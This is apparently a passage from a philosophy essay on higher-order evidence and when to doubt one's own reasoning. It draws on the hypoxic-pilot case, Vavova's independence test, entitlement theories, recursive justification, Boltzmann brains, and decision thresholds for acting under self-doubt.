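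He might argue that his answer is correct, that people affected by the drug almost never get the correct answer, and that he must therefore be immune. Christensen thinks this would be absurd, even if he is among the 20 per cent who are immune. The experimenters have videos of affected subjects confidently making the same argument about their wrong answers. Yet the argument isn't circular in either of the usual ways, since none of its premises assumes that he is immune, and its rules of logic are reliable whether he is immune or not.

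Christensen concludes that the person has to "bracket" his reasoning about Ferdinand, at least to some extent, when he judges how reliable it was. The person can still use what he knows about the drug. Similarly, Aisha can use her altitude and the 60 per cent figure, but she can't argue that because there is enough fuel and she concluded that there is, she must be one of the pilots who got it right.

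Evidence that one's judgement is impaired differs from ordinary counter-evidence because it gives a person reason to distrust their own reasoning. Suppose a juror is convinced that Jocko committed a murder, and then learns that Jocko has an identical twin who fits all the evidence. The juror can keep reasoning about the best explanation as before, and that reasoning no longer points to Jocko alone. If the juror instead learns that someone has slipped him a drug that distorts judgements about explanations, the case against Jocko is as strong as ever, but the juror can't trust himself to assess it. Another juror who knows about the drug but hasn't taken it can remain sure that Jocko is guilty.

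Christensen accepts that people who set good reasoning aside fall short of an ideal of logic, as when someone understands a valid proof and still doubts its conclusion. He thinks even a perfect reasoner would sometimes have to do this, because it could receive misleading evidence that it was impaired.

### Objections to giving way

Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that this drawback is a sign of a contradiction. If a good rule of inference requires someone to believe a conclusion, it still requires this after they hear about the drug, because the premises haven't changed. If a second good rule requires them to give up any belief that they have evidence they formed improperly, they must also suspend judgement about the conclusion, so they can't follow both rules.

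One way out is to build exceptions into the first rule. For example, people could trust their eyes except when they have evidence that they are misjudging how things look to them. But someone could also have evidence that they are misapplying this amended rule, so it would need another exception, and Lasonen-Aarnio sees no end to this. Christensen discusses an "Über-rule" that specifies the right response to every possible body of evidence. Lasonen-Aarnio asks what it would prescribe for someone who hears from a trustworthy oracle that its prescription for their present situation is wrong. Its defenders could reply that it prescribes nothing in that case, but she doubts that anyone could state such a rule in finite terms or use it as a guide.

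She also considers accepting that the two rules conflict and that the person can't be fully rational. She asks why, in that case, giving up the belief would be the lesser failure. She concludes that a belief can be rational even when there is strong evidence that it isn't.

Christensen compares the conflict to having to break a promise to relieve someone's suffering. There may be a best thing to do, but keeping promises is still valuable. The comparison explains how the best response can involve a loss, but not how to weigh the two rules. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, replies that Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument fails against some theories on which higher-order evidence can defeat a belief. He thinks two further problems she raises do threaten those theories, although he criticises one for relying on an assumption that nobody can justify.

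A rule with one exception would be enough for Aisha, because she has evidence of one kind of error and a figure for how common it is. Lasonen-Aarnio's argument is more damaging to the general claim that evidence of a flaw always defeats a belief.

Michael Titelbaum, another defender of the steadfast view, starts from the principle that nobody can rationally hold a belief while believing that rationality forbids it. Suppose Aisha's evidence requires her to be confident about the fuel. If she could rationally believe that her evidence forbids this confidence, she would have to either hold a belief she thinks is forbidden or give up one her evidence requires. Titelbaum infers that it is never rational to be mistaken about what rationality requires, however misleading one's evidence is.

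A calibrationist can accept Titelbaum's principle but deny the disputed claim that Aisha's evidence still requires 99 per cent confidence once it includes her altitude. Aisha also only has to be unsure which answer the gauges support. She doesn't have to believe that such confidence is forbidden.

### A plan carried out perfectly and a plan carried out by a pilot

Schoenfield compares the two views by how accurate they would make Aisha's beliefs. She measures accuracy with strictly proper scoring rules, under which people always expect their own degrees of confidence to score better than any others. One such rule squares the difference between 1 and a person's confidence in the true answer, then subtracts the result from 1. Someone who is 99 per cent confident in an answer scores 0.9999 if it is true and 0.0199 if it is false.

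This table gives the average scores for three plans under that rule:

| Aisha's confidence in the answer she reaches | If she always finds the answer that the evidence supports | If her answer is true 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (steadfast) | 0.990 | 0.608 |
| 80% (a compromise) | 0.954 | 0.720 |
| 60% (calibrating) | 0.838 | 0.760 |

The steadfast plan is best if Aisha carries it out perfectly, but the calibrating plan is best if she calculates only as well as pilots at that altitude actually do. Schoenfield proves the second result for any strictly proper scoring rule. If people in the agent's condition are right with frequency *r*, the agent's best plan is to have confidence *r* in whatever answer she reaches.

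She illustrates the difference with holidays. A trip to the moon would be more exciting than camping, but someone who plans to go to the moon will probably spend the holiday moping at home. A person choosing between plans should ask what would happen if they made each one, including how they might fail to carry it out.

The usual rule for updating beliefs also supports the steadfast view. Under this rule, when people learn something, they should adopt the probabilities they previously assigned conditional on it. On Sunday, Aisha can ask how likely she is to have enough fuel if Monday's gauges support that conclusion and she is hypoxic. The answer is 99 per cent, since hypoxia doesn't use up fuel. If she follows this rule on Monday, she remains 99 per cent confident that she has enough fuel.

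A calibrationist might object that on Monday Aisha learns that she is impaired *now*, which she couldn't have learned on Sunday. Schoenfield answers with the example of a café. Suppose it is Sunday. If the café is open today, it is probably open on public holidays too, but learning tomorrow that it is "open today" would show only that it opens on Mondays. So the plan that maximises expected accuracy has people update on the fact that they will learn a certain thing at a certain time, rather than treating "today" and "now" as if they still referred to the day of planning. This again gives 99 per cent for Aisha.

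The calibrationist could then ask why Aisha should care on Monday about her probabilities on Sunday. Schoenfield points out that Aisha can't use Monday's probabilities to decide between staying at 99 per cent and moving to 60, because she will expect whichever one she adopts to be the most accurate.

So, judged by accuracy, the steadfast view is right about what the gauges support, and the calibrating view about how a pilot should plan to respond to them. Someone writing safety instructions for pilots should choose the calibrating plan, since only pilots will follow it.

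Hedden and Dorst (2022) argue that almost all evidence is partly higher-order, which would make the usual updating rule fail almost everywhere, not just in cases like Aisha's. Elmitt (2026) replies that this conclusion rests on confusing two kinds of higher-order evidence. She argues that once we separate them, we can accept Hedden and Dorst's observation and still keep the standard rules in most cases.

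### Using the same brain to apply the figure

Aisha also needs her brain to read the altimeter, remember the 60 per cent figure and apply it to her own answer. If hypoxia can spoil a fuel calculation, it may spoil these steps too. Schoenfield sets the problem aside by assuming that the impairment doesn't affect Aisha's ability to calibrate.

Her result doesn't need such a strong assumption. Suppose Aisha plans to calibrate but sometimes forgets and stays 99 per cent confident. Her average score will then be between 0.608, the score for the steadfast plan, and 0.760, the score for always calibrating. She would do worse than the steadfast plan only if the impairment caused a more harmful mistake, such as sometimes becoming only 1 per cent confident in her own answer, which has an average score of 0.412. If she did this at random, she would have to do it about 44 per cent of the time before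 the steadfast plan was better.

But this calculation also takes reasoning, and Aisha could doubt that as well. Christensen (2018) writes in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case* that people often have no choice but to judge their own epistemic performance. Aisha has to decide which of her own judgements to use.

The pilot should set aside the fuel calculation and anything she inferred from it, such as the belief that she is still thinking clearly because she got the right answer. She still has to rely on the evidence that she is at risk, on the 60 per cent figure, and on enough reasoning to connect that figure to her answer. The figure describes how pilots do at complex calculations, not whether they can read a dial or remember a number, so it gives her no reason to doubt those steps to the same degree.

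If she also had evidence that hypoxic pilots misread altimeters, she would still have reason to doubt the calculation, because if hypoxia made her misread the altimeter, she is hypoxic. Learning that hypoxia distorts memories of statistics would be more serious, because the true figure could then be 95 per cent or 20 per cent, and she wouldn't know how far to lower her confidence.

Before take-off, when her judgement is better, Aisha could write on a card how far to trust her calculations at each altitude. Christensen considers a similar idea, in which someone who has taken a drug relies on remembering how confident they were beforehand. This helps unless the drug also distorts those memories. With the card, Aisha doesn't have to remember the figure, but she still has to read the card and act on it. She could also radio someone on the ground, who can check the calculation without having to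 doubt it because of her altitude.

### A test for when to doubt

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or on the evidence and arguments for it. Being mistaken includes being irrational or unreliable as well as being wrong. This test would let Aisha stop doubting. If any possible impairment were a reason for doubt, she could never stop, because each step of her reasoning could be faulty.

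Her main example is a psychology experiment. You watch a video, read some data and become convinced that pet therapy helps elderly patients. The experimenters then tell you that half the videos contained hidden images that made people misread the data. You can't argue that pet therapy does work, that you believe it does, and that you must therefore have seen a harmless video, because that argument relies on the belief in question. If you set that belief aside, there is a 50 per cent chance that your video contained the hidden images, so you should become less confident.

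The experimenter might also be under the influence of hidden images, as anyone might be, but she has no evidence that she is, so she doesn't have to revise anything. Vavova draws the same distinction with two conversations over coffee. In the first, a friend remarks that you might both be brains in vats, with someone stimulating your brains to produce the experience of having coffee. In the second, she confesses that she tossed a coin yesterday and that, if it landed heads, she put your brain in a vat. Only the second conversation gives you evidence that you are a brain in a vat, with a 50 per cent chance that it's true.

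The test gives Aisha a reason to doubt her fuel calculation, because she can learn about hypoxia without first working out how much fuel she has. It doesn't give her a reason to doubt her reading of the altimeter merely because people sometimes misread altimeters. It blocks Hume's regress for the same reason.

A stricter test would require people to revise any belief unless they had independent reason to think they were *not* mistaken. Vavova rejects this test because nobody could pass it for all their beliefs at once. She imagines a philosopher whose beliefs all depend on one basic belief. To assess that belief independently, he would have to set aside everything he believes, leaving nothing to assess it with. He would therefore have to give up the belief under the stricter test, but not under Vavova's own, because without other beliefs he can't have evidence that he is mistaken.

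Her test therefore treats a doubt about one belief differently from a doubt about all of them. Strangely, it would require large revisions if hypoxia ruined most of Aisha's judgements but left her able to understand evidence about her condition, and none if hypoxia ruined them all. Vavova thinks this isn't arbitrary, since people can recognise evidence only by taking some other beliefs for granted. That seems right, but requiring no revisions in the second case doesn't make her judgements there any more reliable.

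People who doubt a belief can set it aside and consider how things look without it. Sometimes they follow what this perspective recommends, and sometimes they keep the belief anyway. Schoenfield (2022) argues that no reasoning aimed at truth or accuracy can determine when to follow it, so nobody can justify giving up beliefs in cases like Aisha's without becoming sceptical about everything.

Vavova can answer that people should follow this perspective when it contains evidence of error, as Aisha's does. But Schoenfield could ask why Aisha should trust a view that leaves out her calculation over one that includes it. She expects 99 per cent to be more accurate if she includes the calculation, and 60 per cent if she leaves it out. Vavova's test is consistent and describes where sensible people draw the line, but it doesn't prove to someone on either side that they should accept it.

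### Whether a predictor is a good reason for doubt

An agent that knows about a predictor may have this kind of evidence that it is only the predictor's model. Knowing that a predictor exists isn't enough, because the predictor may work from people's genes without modelling anyone. Someone who has only heard that somebody models people is in nearly the same position as the person in Vavova's first conversation over coffee, whose friend only mentions a possibility.

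Counterfactual Mugging is much more like the second conversation. A fair coin determines whether the agent that seems to see tails is actual or modelled, and the agent knows that Omega runs a model after heads. This gives the agent a good reason to doubt that the coin landed tails. The reason is independent of what the agent seems to see, because the agent can know how the game works without it.

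The agent can keep trusting its memory of the rules while it doubts the coin, because an accurate model would remember the same rules. But if it also wonders whether Omega invented the rules for the model, it has to set aside its belief that the game works as described, which was its reason for thinking it might be a model. Without other evidence about Omega, it has only a bare possibility left, and Vavova's test doesn't require it to revise anything.

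The agent's situation also differs from Aisha's because a modelled agent can reason well from a false input. Knowing about the predictor is therefore no reason to distrust one's arithmetic, unless the predictor alters the results of calculations, as Omega does in one version of the mugging with a digit of pi. Lasonen-Aarnio similarly notes that evidence of being a brain in a vat may not count as higher-order evidence at all, since many philosophers think an unsuspecting brain in a vat is rational to trust its experience.

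Vavova's test is about how much to change a belief, and even a small change can alter a decision. For example, in Counterfactual Mugging, an agent that cares about what the actual agent receives should pay even if it is 98 per cent confident that it is the actual agent.

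## Reasons for trusting some reasoning without a prior check

Vavova's test allows an agent to keep trusting a judgement if the agent has no independent evidence of error. The test assumes that the judgement deserved some trust to begin with. An agent can't establish that by checking all its reasoning before using any, because checking also takes reasoning. Philosophers have looked for other grounds for this trust. Some would justify believing that one's reasoning is reliable, while others would justify only acting on it.

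### Doubt also takes reasoning

In *The Last Word* (1997), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that nobody can criticise reasoning without using it. Suppose an agent suspects that someone has tampered with its brain so that it would believe 2 + 2 = 4 even if this were false. To act on the suspicion, it has to reason that tampering makes beliefs unreliable, that its own belief may come from tampering, and that it therefore shouldn't rely on that belief. An agent that distrusted every inference couldn't reach this conclusion. Someone who calls logic a mere habit of human brains has the same difficulty, because they need logic and evidence to argue for that view.

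Burge makes the related claim that critical reasoning requires an entitlement to rely on one's judgements about one's own thoughts. To criticise their own reasoning, a person has to notice that they believe something, see that their reasons for it are weak, and give it up. If they had no right to rely on their judgement about what they believe, finding the weakness would give them no reason to change anything. According to Graham and Pedersen's *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, Burge distinguished entitlement from justification in 1993. In his sense, people can be entitled to rely on something without being able to say what entitles them.

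This entitlement would cover very little of what a modelled agent thinks. The agent can be right that it believes box B is empty, but it has no similar guarantee that the box is empty.

Having to rely on something doesn't make it reliable. A person with only one watch has to tell the time by it, even though it may be slow. A sceptic can also argue without endorsing any reasoning, by showing that the agent's own standards lead to doubt. Nagel's defenders can answer that if an argument ends by discrediting every argument, the agent has at least as much reason to reject one of its steps as to accept its conclusion. That seems right, but all the agent's reasoning might still be worthless, even though the agent can't have a good argument that it is. Nagel's point also doesn't protect any particular method from doubt, since an agent can doubt its multiplication and check it by repeated addition.

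### Methods that nobody could do without

Some philosophers think that needing a method can help justify it. Enoch and Schechter, in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, start with inference to the best explanation, which people use when they see wet streets and conclude that it has rained. They call a method basic if it supports a thinker's other methods and no other method supports it. An argument for such a method must use either the method itself, which is circular, or another method, which by definition gives it no support. So it may seem that nothing justifies a basic method.

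One argument for trusting some reasoning without checking it first is that justification has to stop somewhere and may as well stop with that reasoning. Enoch and Schechter find this inadequate, because people could also stop at wishful thinking, or at a rule of accepting the third-worst explanation. Something must distinguish the good stopping places from the bad ones.

Their proposal is that rationality requires people to engage in certain projects, such as explaining the world around them, deciding what to do, planning ahead and evaluating their own thinking. A thinker is justified in using a basic method if two conditions hold for one of these projects:

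- The thinker can succeed in the project by using the method.
- The thinker can't succeed in the project if the method is ineffective.

Someone who plans to take an umbrella if it rains has to conclude, when it does rain, that it is time to take the umbrella. This inference is modus ponens, and if it were unreliable, nobody could plan for contingencies. The thinker is justified in using it without first having a justified belief that it works. That justification is provisional, so it can be overridden by contrary evidence, such as a pilot's evidence that she may be short of oxygen.

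Enoch and Schechter take the idea from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who described a blind man lost in the mountains who feels a trail with his stick. The trail may lead over a precipice, but if he has any way out, it is by following the trail. Following it is therefore sensible, even though he has no reason to believe that he will survive.

That example also supports the objection that needing a method may justify using it but not believing its results, since the man's need for a safe trail is no evidence that the trail is safe. Enoch and Schechter answer that rationality doesn't require anyone to pursue survival, and that the man can follow the trail without believing it is safe, whereas nobody can explain the world without forming beliefs by some method. They add that their account is a theorist's explanation of which methods are justified, and that thinkers don't have to use it as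 an argument for their own methods.

They test the account with a case in which someone will distort your perception unless you adopt a method that would otherwise be unjustified. The threat gives you a reason to use that method alongside ordinary inference, but you would still explain the world by ordinary inference alone. The second condition therefore fails, and the account doesn't justify the method.

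Enoch and Schechter can distinguish needing a method from merely benefiting from it. They are less successful at explaining why needing a method should have anything to do with whether its conclusions are true, since we may need to pursue a project that cannot succeed. Their argument also can't single out one rule from a family of similar ones, so it is better at justifying the family than at settling disputes within it. Critics showed that infinitely many rival rules of prediction pass Reichenbach's test as well as his own rule does, and a rule that ranks explanations slightly differently from ours might likewise pass Enoch and Schechter's. They accept that a rule closely related to ours might work just as well.

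Crispin Wright applies the idea of entitlement to what an inquiry takes for granted. As Pedersen's *Entitlements, good and bad* states his account, people are warranted in trusting certain basic propositions behind their inquiries as long as they have no sufficient reason to think them false. Wright also requires that any attempt to justify such a proposition would rely on others that are no more secure. For example, an agent that reads "even" off a calculator takes for granted that its eyes are working. It could ask a friend to read the display, but it would then be taking its hearing for granted. Wright called the 2004 paper that introduced the idea *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)* because people have the warrant without having done anything to earn it.

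Jenkins (2007), in *Entitlement and rationality*, examines several ways to defend the claim that such an entitlement makes it rational, from the point of view of truth and knowledge, to accept a proposition, and concludes that none of them works. An astrologer's inquiries depend on the assumption that the planets influence people's lives, but this doesn't make the assumption any more reasonable. Wright can reply that there is plenty of evidence against astrology, but that reply wouldn't apply to a newly invented subject that nobody has tested. Enoch and Schechter's restriction to projects that rationality requires is more useful here, because rationality doesn't require anyone to take up astrology.

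Wright can also say that an entitlement supports trust, which is weaker than belief. An agent can trust its eyes, meaning that it relies on them without doubt, while admitting that it has no evidence that they work. This makes his position easier to defend, but it also concedes much of Jenkins's criticism.

Paul Boghossian argues more narrowly that people can blamelessly infer by modus ponens without first justifying it. On his account, part of having the concept "if" is being disposed to reason this way. Nobody could acquire the concept and then wait for a justification before using it, as Carroll's Tortoise seems to do.

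But some concepts come with bad rules. The logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", with one rule that lets people infer "P tonk Q" from P and another that lets them infer Q from "P tonk Q". Together, the rules let anyone infer anything from anything. Boghossian answers that only concepts without such defects give an entitlement. That rules out "tonk", but he then has to explain what makes a concept defective, and an agent may need modus ponens to apply that explanation. Critics also point to Vann McGee, a logician who plainly understood the word "if" but published supposed counterexamples to modus ponens. Even if Boghossian can answer his critics, his account doesn't easily extend to memory or perception, where no single concept obliges people to trust what they seem to remember or see.

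### Examining a mind with the same mind

Even if an agent must begin by trusting its methods, it can examine them later. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, argues that it should examine all of them, including the ones it is using to do the examining. It can ask how often its brain has been right, on what kinds of problem, and whether a brain with its history is likely to reason well. It has to use its present brain to answer, but it would also have to use that brain to decide to trust something else.

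Yudkowsky distinguishes trusting reasoning without a prior check from treating it as beyond question. He wants every belief to have a justification, and he accepts that some justifications will be circular. For example, he believes the future will resemble the past partly because that belief has worked well before. If a principle fails examination, the agent should change it and then re-examine everything with the improved principle.

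He uses an urn to show how much an agent's starting assumptions matter. Someone draws nine balls from it, three red and six white. If the agent assumes that each ball has the same fixed chance of being red, and that this chance was equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. If it assumes that the urn started with ten red and ten white balls, and that nobody puts balls back, the probability is 7/11, because seven of the remaining 11 balls are red. Drawing a white ball therefore makes the first agent expect red less and the second expect it more.

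Yudkowsky admits that a bad way of reasoning can be justified by its own standards. He imagines minds that think an event is less likely the more often it has happened. If someone asks why they keep reasoning in a way that always fails, they answer that it has never worked before, which by their standards is an excellent reason to expect it to work next time.

In a regular world, ordinary induction usually succeeds, which by its own standard is a reason to trust it. The reverse method, which expects past patterns to break, usually fails there, but by its own standard that failure is also a reason to trust it. If the world changed so that patterns reliably broke, induction would begin to fail and the reverse method would begin to succeed, and each method's record would then count against it by its own standard. Because both methods pass or fail their own tests in the same worlds, an agent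 can't choose between them by checking which one passes.

Yudkowsky answers that natural selection would have eliminated brains that reasoned so badly. This gives someone who already reasons normally a good explanation of why their brain might be reliable. It won't persuade the other minds, who don't expect what happened to their ancestors to happen again. He says he isn't trying to persuade a philosopher who starts with no assumptions, which he compares to explaining an argument to a rock.

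Self-examination is more useful for finding particular faults. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that one of its methods is sound, that a sound method always passes a certain test, and that an unsound one passes half the time. If the method passes, the agent should raise its confidence to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 95 per cent. If the method fails, the agent should reject it. But if unsound methods also always pass, the agent's confidence should stay at 90 per cent after a pass.

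Someone could write on a sheet of paper that everything on it is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. Judged only by what is written on it, the sheet would be correct whatever helium weighed. Yudkowsky says we reject it when we ask how the writing could have come to match the atom and find no connection between them. The useful loops therefore involve other beliefs that could have counted against the method. The agent in the 90 per cent example still has to trust its estimate of how often unsound methods pass. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the agent from having this partial confidence.

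Chris Leong describes a similar loop in the study of counterfactuals, which he thinks people at least partly construct. If counterfactuals are an inescapable part of how people interpret the world, people can understand them only by using them. If they are instead a tool that people adopted, justifying it means using counterfactuals to imagine having adopted a different tool and how that tool would have done in various circumstances.

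Leong acknowledges the objection that even if justifying counterfactuals requires counterfactuals, they might still make sense to someone who doesn't already use them. He replies that a machine could manipulate the symbols without having the concept, but it wouldn't understand what it was doing. Another commenter on his argument saw nothing special about counterfactuals, since any claim leads to the same kind of loop if someone asks for its justification often enough. In either case, an agent can't use the loop to choose a theory of counterfactuals. Someone who imagines choices by Pearl's method and someone who imagines a different output of their own algorithm can each defend their approach by using it.

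The loop can still lead to improvement. For example, an agent might use causal decision theory to argue for functional decision theory, and then examine the new theory. The argument is evidence for the new theory only to the extent that the old one was good enough for the agent to recognise an improvement.

### Theories that take away their own evidence

A doubt can also be so broad that it undermines the evidence for it. A Boltzmann brain is a conscious brain that forms when matter randomly fluctuates into the right arrangement. It usually lasts only a moment, but it can have detailed memories of a life that never happened. Stars burn for a limited time, so ordinary observers can exist only during part of a universe's history, while random fluctuations could continue almost forever. Maggiani explains in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains* that the standard model of cosmology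 seems to predict that Boltzmann brains will vastly outnumber ordinary observers if the model holds indefinitely.

In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), the physicist Sean Carroll argues that nobody can reasonably accept a theory with this consequence:

1. Suppose that the evidence supports a theory on which nearly everyone with my memories and experiences is a random fluctuation.
2. Then I am probably a random fluctuation too.
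3. In that case, what I remember of physics, including the evidence for the theory, is also random.
4. So I have no reason to believe the theory.

He calls such a theory cognitively unstable. He also considers someone who tries to check whether they are a random fluctuation by looking twice at the background radiation left over from the early universe. They expect that a fluctuation would have disappeared before the second look, and the radiation is still there. But in a universe of this kind, nearly everyone who remembers looking twice is also a fluctuation, with a false memory of having looked.

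Carroll acknowledges that the argument removes the support for the theory without showing that it is false. A universe could be full of Boltzmann brains whether or not anybody in it had good reason to think so. He responds by giving unstable theories a prior probability of zero, or very near it, because believing one is "no way to go through life".

Maggiani reports two objections to this rule. Matthew Kotzen imagines a conspiracy that controls all of a person's evidence, including the evidence about the conspiracy. The person could never have trustworthy evidence for it, but it might still deserve more than a negligible probability. Elga imagines that people set out to build a machine that will create vast numbers of deceived observers if a nuclear war ever starts. Under Carroll's rule, they should then be almost certain that there will be no war or that something will stop them from building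 the machine. It would be absurd to prevent wars this way. The rule makes sense for deciding which theories scientists should work on, but not as a source of information about the world.

*Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024) locates the mistake in an earlier step. People know about the laws and history of the universe only through records and memories. Records are reliable only if entropy, a measure of disorder, was increasing in the recent past, but the Boltzmann-brain hypothesis implies that it was decreasing. Someone who uses the records to argue for this hypothesis, which would make them worthless, has relied on only part of what they imply. The argument for being a Boltzmann brain is therefore faulty, but this again leaves open whether one is.

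Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, argues that ordinary probability counts against theories on which Boltzmann brains dominate. Boltzmann brains have every sort of experience, and most possible experiences are disordered. If disordered experiences outnumber ordered ones by a million to one, any particular ordered experience is about a million times less likely on such a theory than on one with only ordinary observers. A person who has an ordered experience should then favour the theory with only ordinary observers, even if the other theory started out a thousand times more probable.

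This calculation treats the person's experience as a random draw from all the experiences in the universe. Carroll distrusts a similar assumption about observers because of a case in which scientists think Jupiter is equally likely to have no intelligent life or a trillion intelligent inhabitants. If people reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in the solar system, the fact that they are human makes it less than 1 per cent likely that the inhabitants exist, although nobody has looked. Page's method would lead to the same strange conclusion, so his argument gives a reason to think Boltzmann-brain theories false only to someone who accepts this way of counting.

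Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, denies that there is any real instability. He imagines that you take a pill without reading the bottle, then read on the label that it is Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If you trust your eyes, you should conclude that you have taken the drug, which would mean that you can't trust your eyes.

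What you should believe depends on what you thought before you looked. Suppose you were certain that the bottle was correctly labelled and that only Labelscramble could make you misread it. Then only the drug could make you see this label, so you should be certain that you took it. This reasoning doesn't depend on your eyes being reliable. Suppose instead that a hundred equally likely things could have gone wrong, including a misprinted label and an eye disease, and that each was equally likely to make you see these words. Then you should be almost certain that something is wrong, but only about 1 per cent confident that it is Labelscramble.

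Elga thinks that evidence for a huge universe might similarly make someone suspect that the evidence is misleading without making them believe they are a Boltzmann brain. They might instead conclude that the universe is small. They could become confident of being a Boltzmann brain only if their evidence were far more likely on that hypothesis than on any other, which he finds implausible. Even then, they would have a stable reason for believing it.

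This is a good reply to Carroll if the doubt concerns only memory. In an earlier draft that Maggiani describes, Elga has people base their beliefs on the fact that their memory produced certain results, without assuming that the results are true. But they also need prior probabilities and a sound way of updating them, and Carroll's third step extends the doubt to reasoning skills. If a random fluctuation also produced someone's grasp of probability, they can't use Elga's calculation to restore their confidence. Elga's argument shows that a doubt about one faculty can keep its support if that support comes from outside the faculty.

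Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2025), in *Why I Am Not a Boltzmann Brain*, reject the second step of Carroll's argument. They argue that evidence for an enormous number of Boltzmann-brain duplicates of you isn't evidence that you are one of them. This conflicts with the principle of equal credence that Elga used in the case of Dr. Evil, so anyone who accepts Elga's reasoning can't easily accept theirs.

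*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) treats the problem as one of choosing a prior rather than one of cosmology. It argues that without an initial preference for some patterns over others, people would have to conclude that they were probably Boltzmann brains even if the universe contained none, because orderly memories would give no reason to expect an orderly future. With a universal prior, which favours patterns that short computer programs can generate, people would make ordinary predictions even if they knew that the universe was full of Boltzmann brains. On this view, Carroll is wrong to reject theories for predicting Boltzmann brains, but right that people have to trust something before they look at any evidence.

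*Realism about the external world* (2026) identifies a person with a state that exists in every ordinary observer and every Boltzmann brain with the same information, and calls it a category mistake to ask which one the person really is. A similar answer would remove the question of whether an agent is the original or the predictor's model, but the agent would still have to decide what to do, because its choice would affect both.

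### Choosing when one's reasoning may be worthless

An agent that can't show that its reasoning is reliable may still have a good reason to act on it. Suppose the agent has to choose between two options, and its reasoning favours the first. The first option is better if the reasoning is sound, and the agent has no reason to prefer either option if the reasoning is worthless. So the agent should choose the first option, even if it thinks its reasoning is unlikely to be sound.

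Pedersen (2009), in *Entitlement, value and rationality*, considers a similar defence of Wright's entitlements, on which trust is a dominant strategy. A dominant strategy does at least as well as its alternatives in every case and better in some. Trusting one's eyes would be dominant if it led to true beliefs when the eyes worked and left one no worse off when they didn't. But if a false belief is worse than no opinion, trust leaves one worse off when the eyes fail, so it isn't dominant.

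The same exception applies to choices. Suppose that acting gains 10 when the agent's reasoning is sound and loses 40 on average when it isn't, while abstaining always yields 0. If the reasoning is sound with probability *s*, acting is better when

10*s* − 40(1 − *s*) > 0,

which is true when *s* is above 0.8. At 90 per cent, acting is worth 5 on average. At 70 per cent, it is worth −5, and the agent should abstain although its reasoning is probably sound.

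The threshold also depends on what happens if the agent does nothing:

| Result of abstaining | When to act |
|---|---|
| 0 whether or not the reasoning is sound | *s* above 80% |
| A loss of 5 whether or not the reasoning is sound | *s* above 70% |
| 0 if the reasoning is sound, a loss of 40 if it isn't | Any *s* above 0 |

Reichenbach's blind man fits the last row. If the trail doesn't lead out, he will die whether he follows it or stays, so even a small chance that it does is enough reason to follow it. The pilot who may be short of oxygen can usually turn back, so her case is closer to the first row.

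An unsound method can also reach the right answer by luck. Suppose acting gains 10 when the conclusion is right and loses 40 when it is wrong. If unsound reasoning is right half the time, acting on it loses 15 on average, and the threshold falls to 15/25, or 60 per cent. The threshold is higher if unsound reasoning tends to be wrong. For example, someone who has taken the drug in Christensen's logic-puzzle case would do badly by betting on their own answers at even odds. The argument for ignoring the unsound cases assumes that bad reasoning picks at random rather than reliably picking the worse option.

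To calculate the 80 per cent, the agent has to rely on its figures for the gain and the loss, its belief that abstaining is safe, and its arithmetic. It can do this if it doubts only its reasoning for acting. If it doubts all its reasoning equally, it has no more reason to think that abstaining is safe than that acting is, so its calculation in favour of abstaining is as doubtful as the one in favour of acting. The original argument for doing whatever seems best then applies again. The exception is therefore a reason to be cautious about particular judgements, but not a reason to do nothing when one doubts everything.

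### Belief, action and blame

Believing well, acting well and being free of blame don't always occur together. Enoch and Schechter consider a person whose experiences are exactly like yours, but whom a demon deceives about the world. They accept that their account may justify your use of inference to the best explanation but not the deceived person's, because that person may have no realistic chance of explaining anything. Yet they don't think the deceived person deserves blame. This result is awkward for an account based on responsible thinking, although they argue that any plausible rival has a similar problem.

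The arguments for unchecked trust support different things:

| Argument | Belief that one's reasoning is reliable | Acting on one's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt takes reasoning | No | Not by itself, but relying on reasoning is blameless |
| Some methods are indispensable | Disputed | Yes, if nothing else could work |
| A mind can examine itself | Partly, if it could have failed the test | Yes, as far as the test supports it |
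| Total doubt removes its own evidence | No | Yes, because the doubt gives no reason to act differently |
| Worthless reasoning favours no option | No | Yes, unless being wrong costs too much |

In the case of the empty box, a modelled agent wrongly believes that it is looking at a real box. Nobody could blame it, because it has the same grounds for the belief as the original agent. If it reasons correctly about the predictor's rule and leaves box A, it still makes the right choice.
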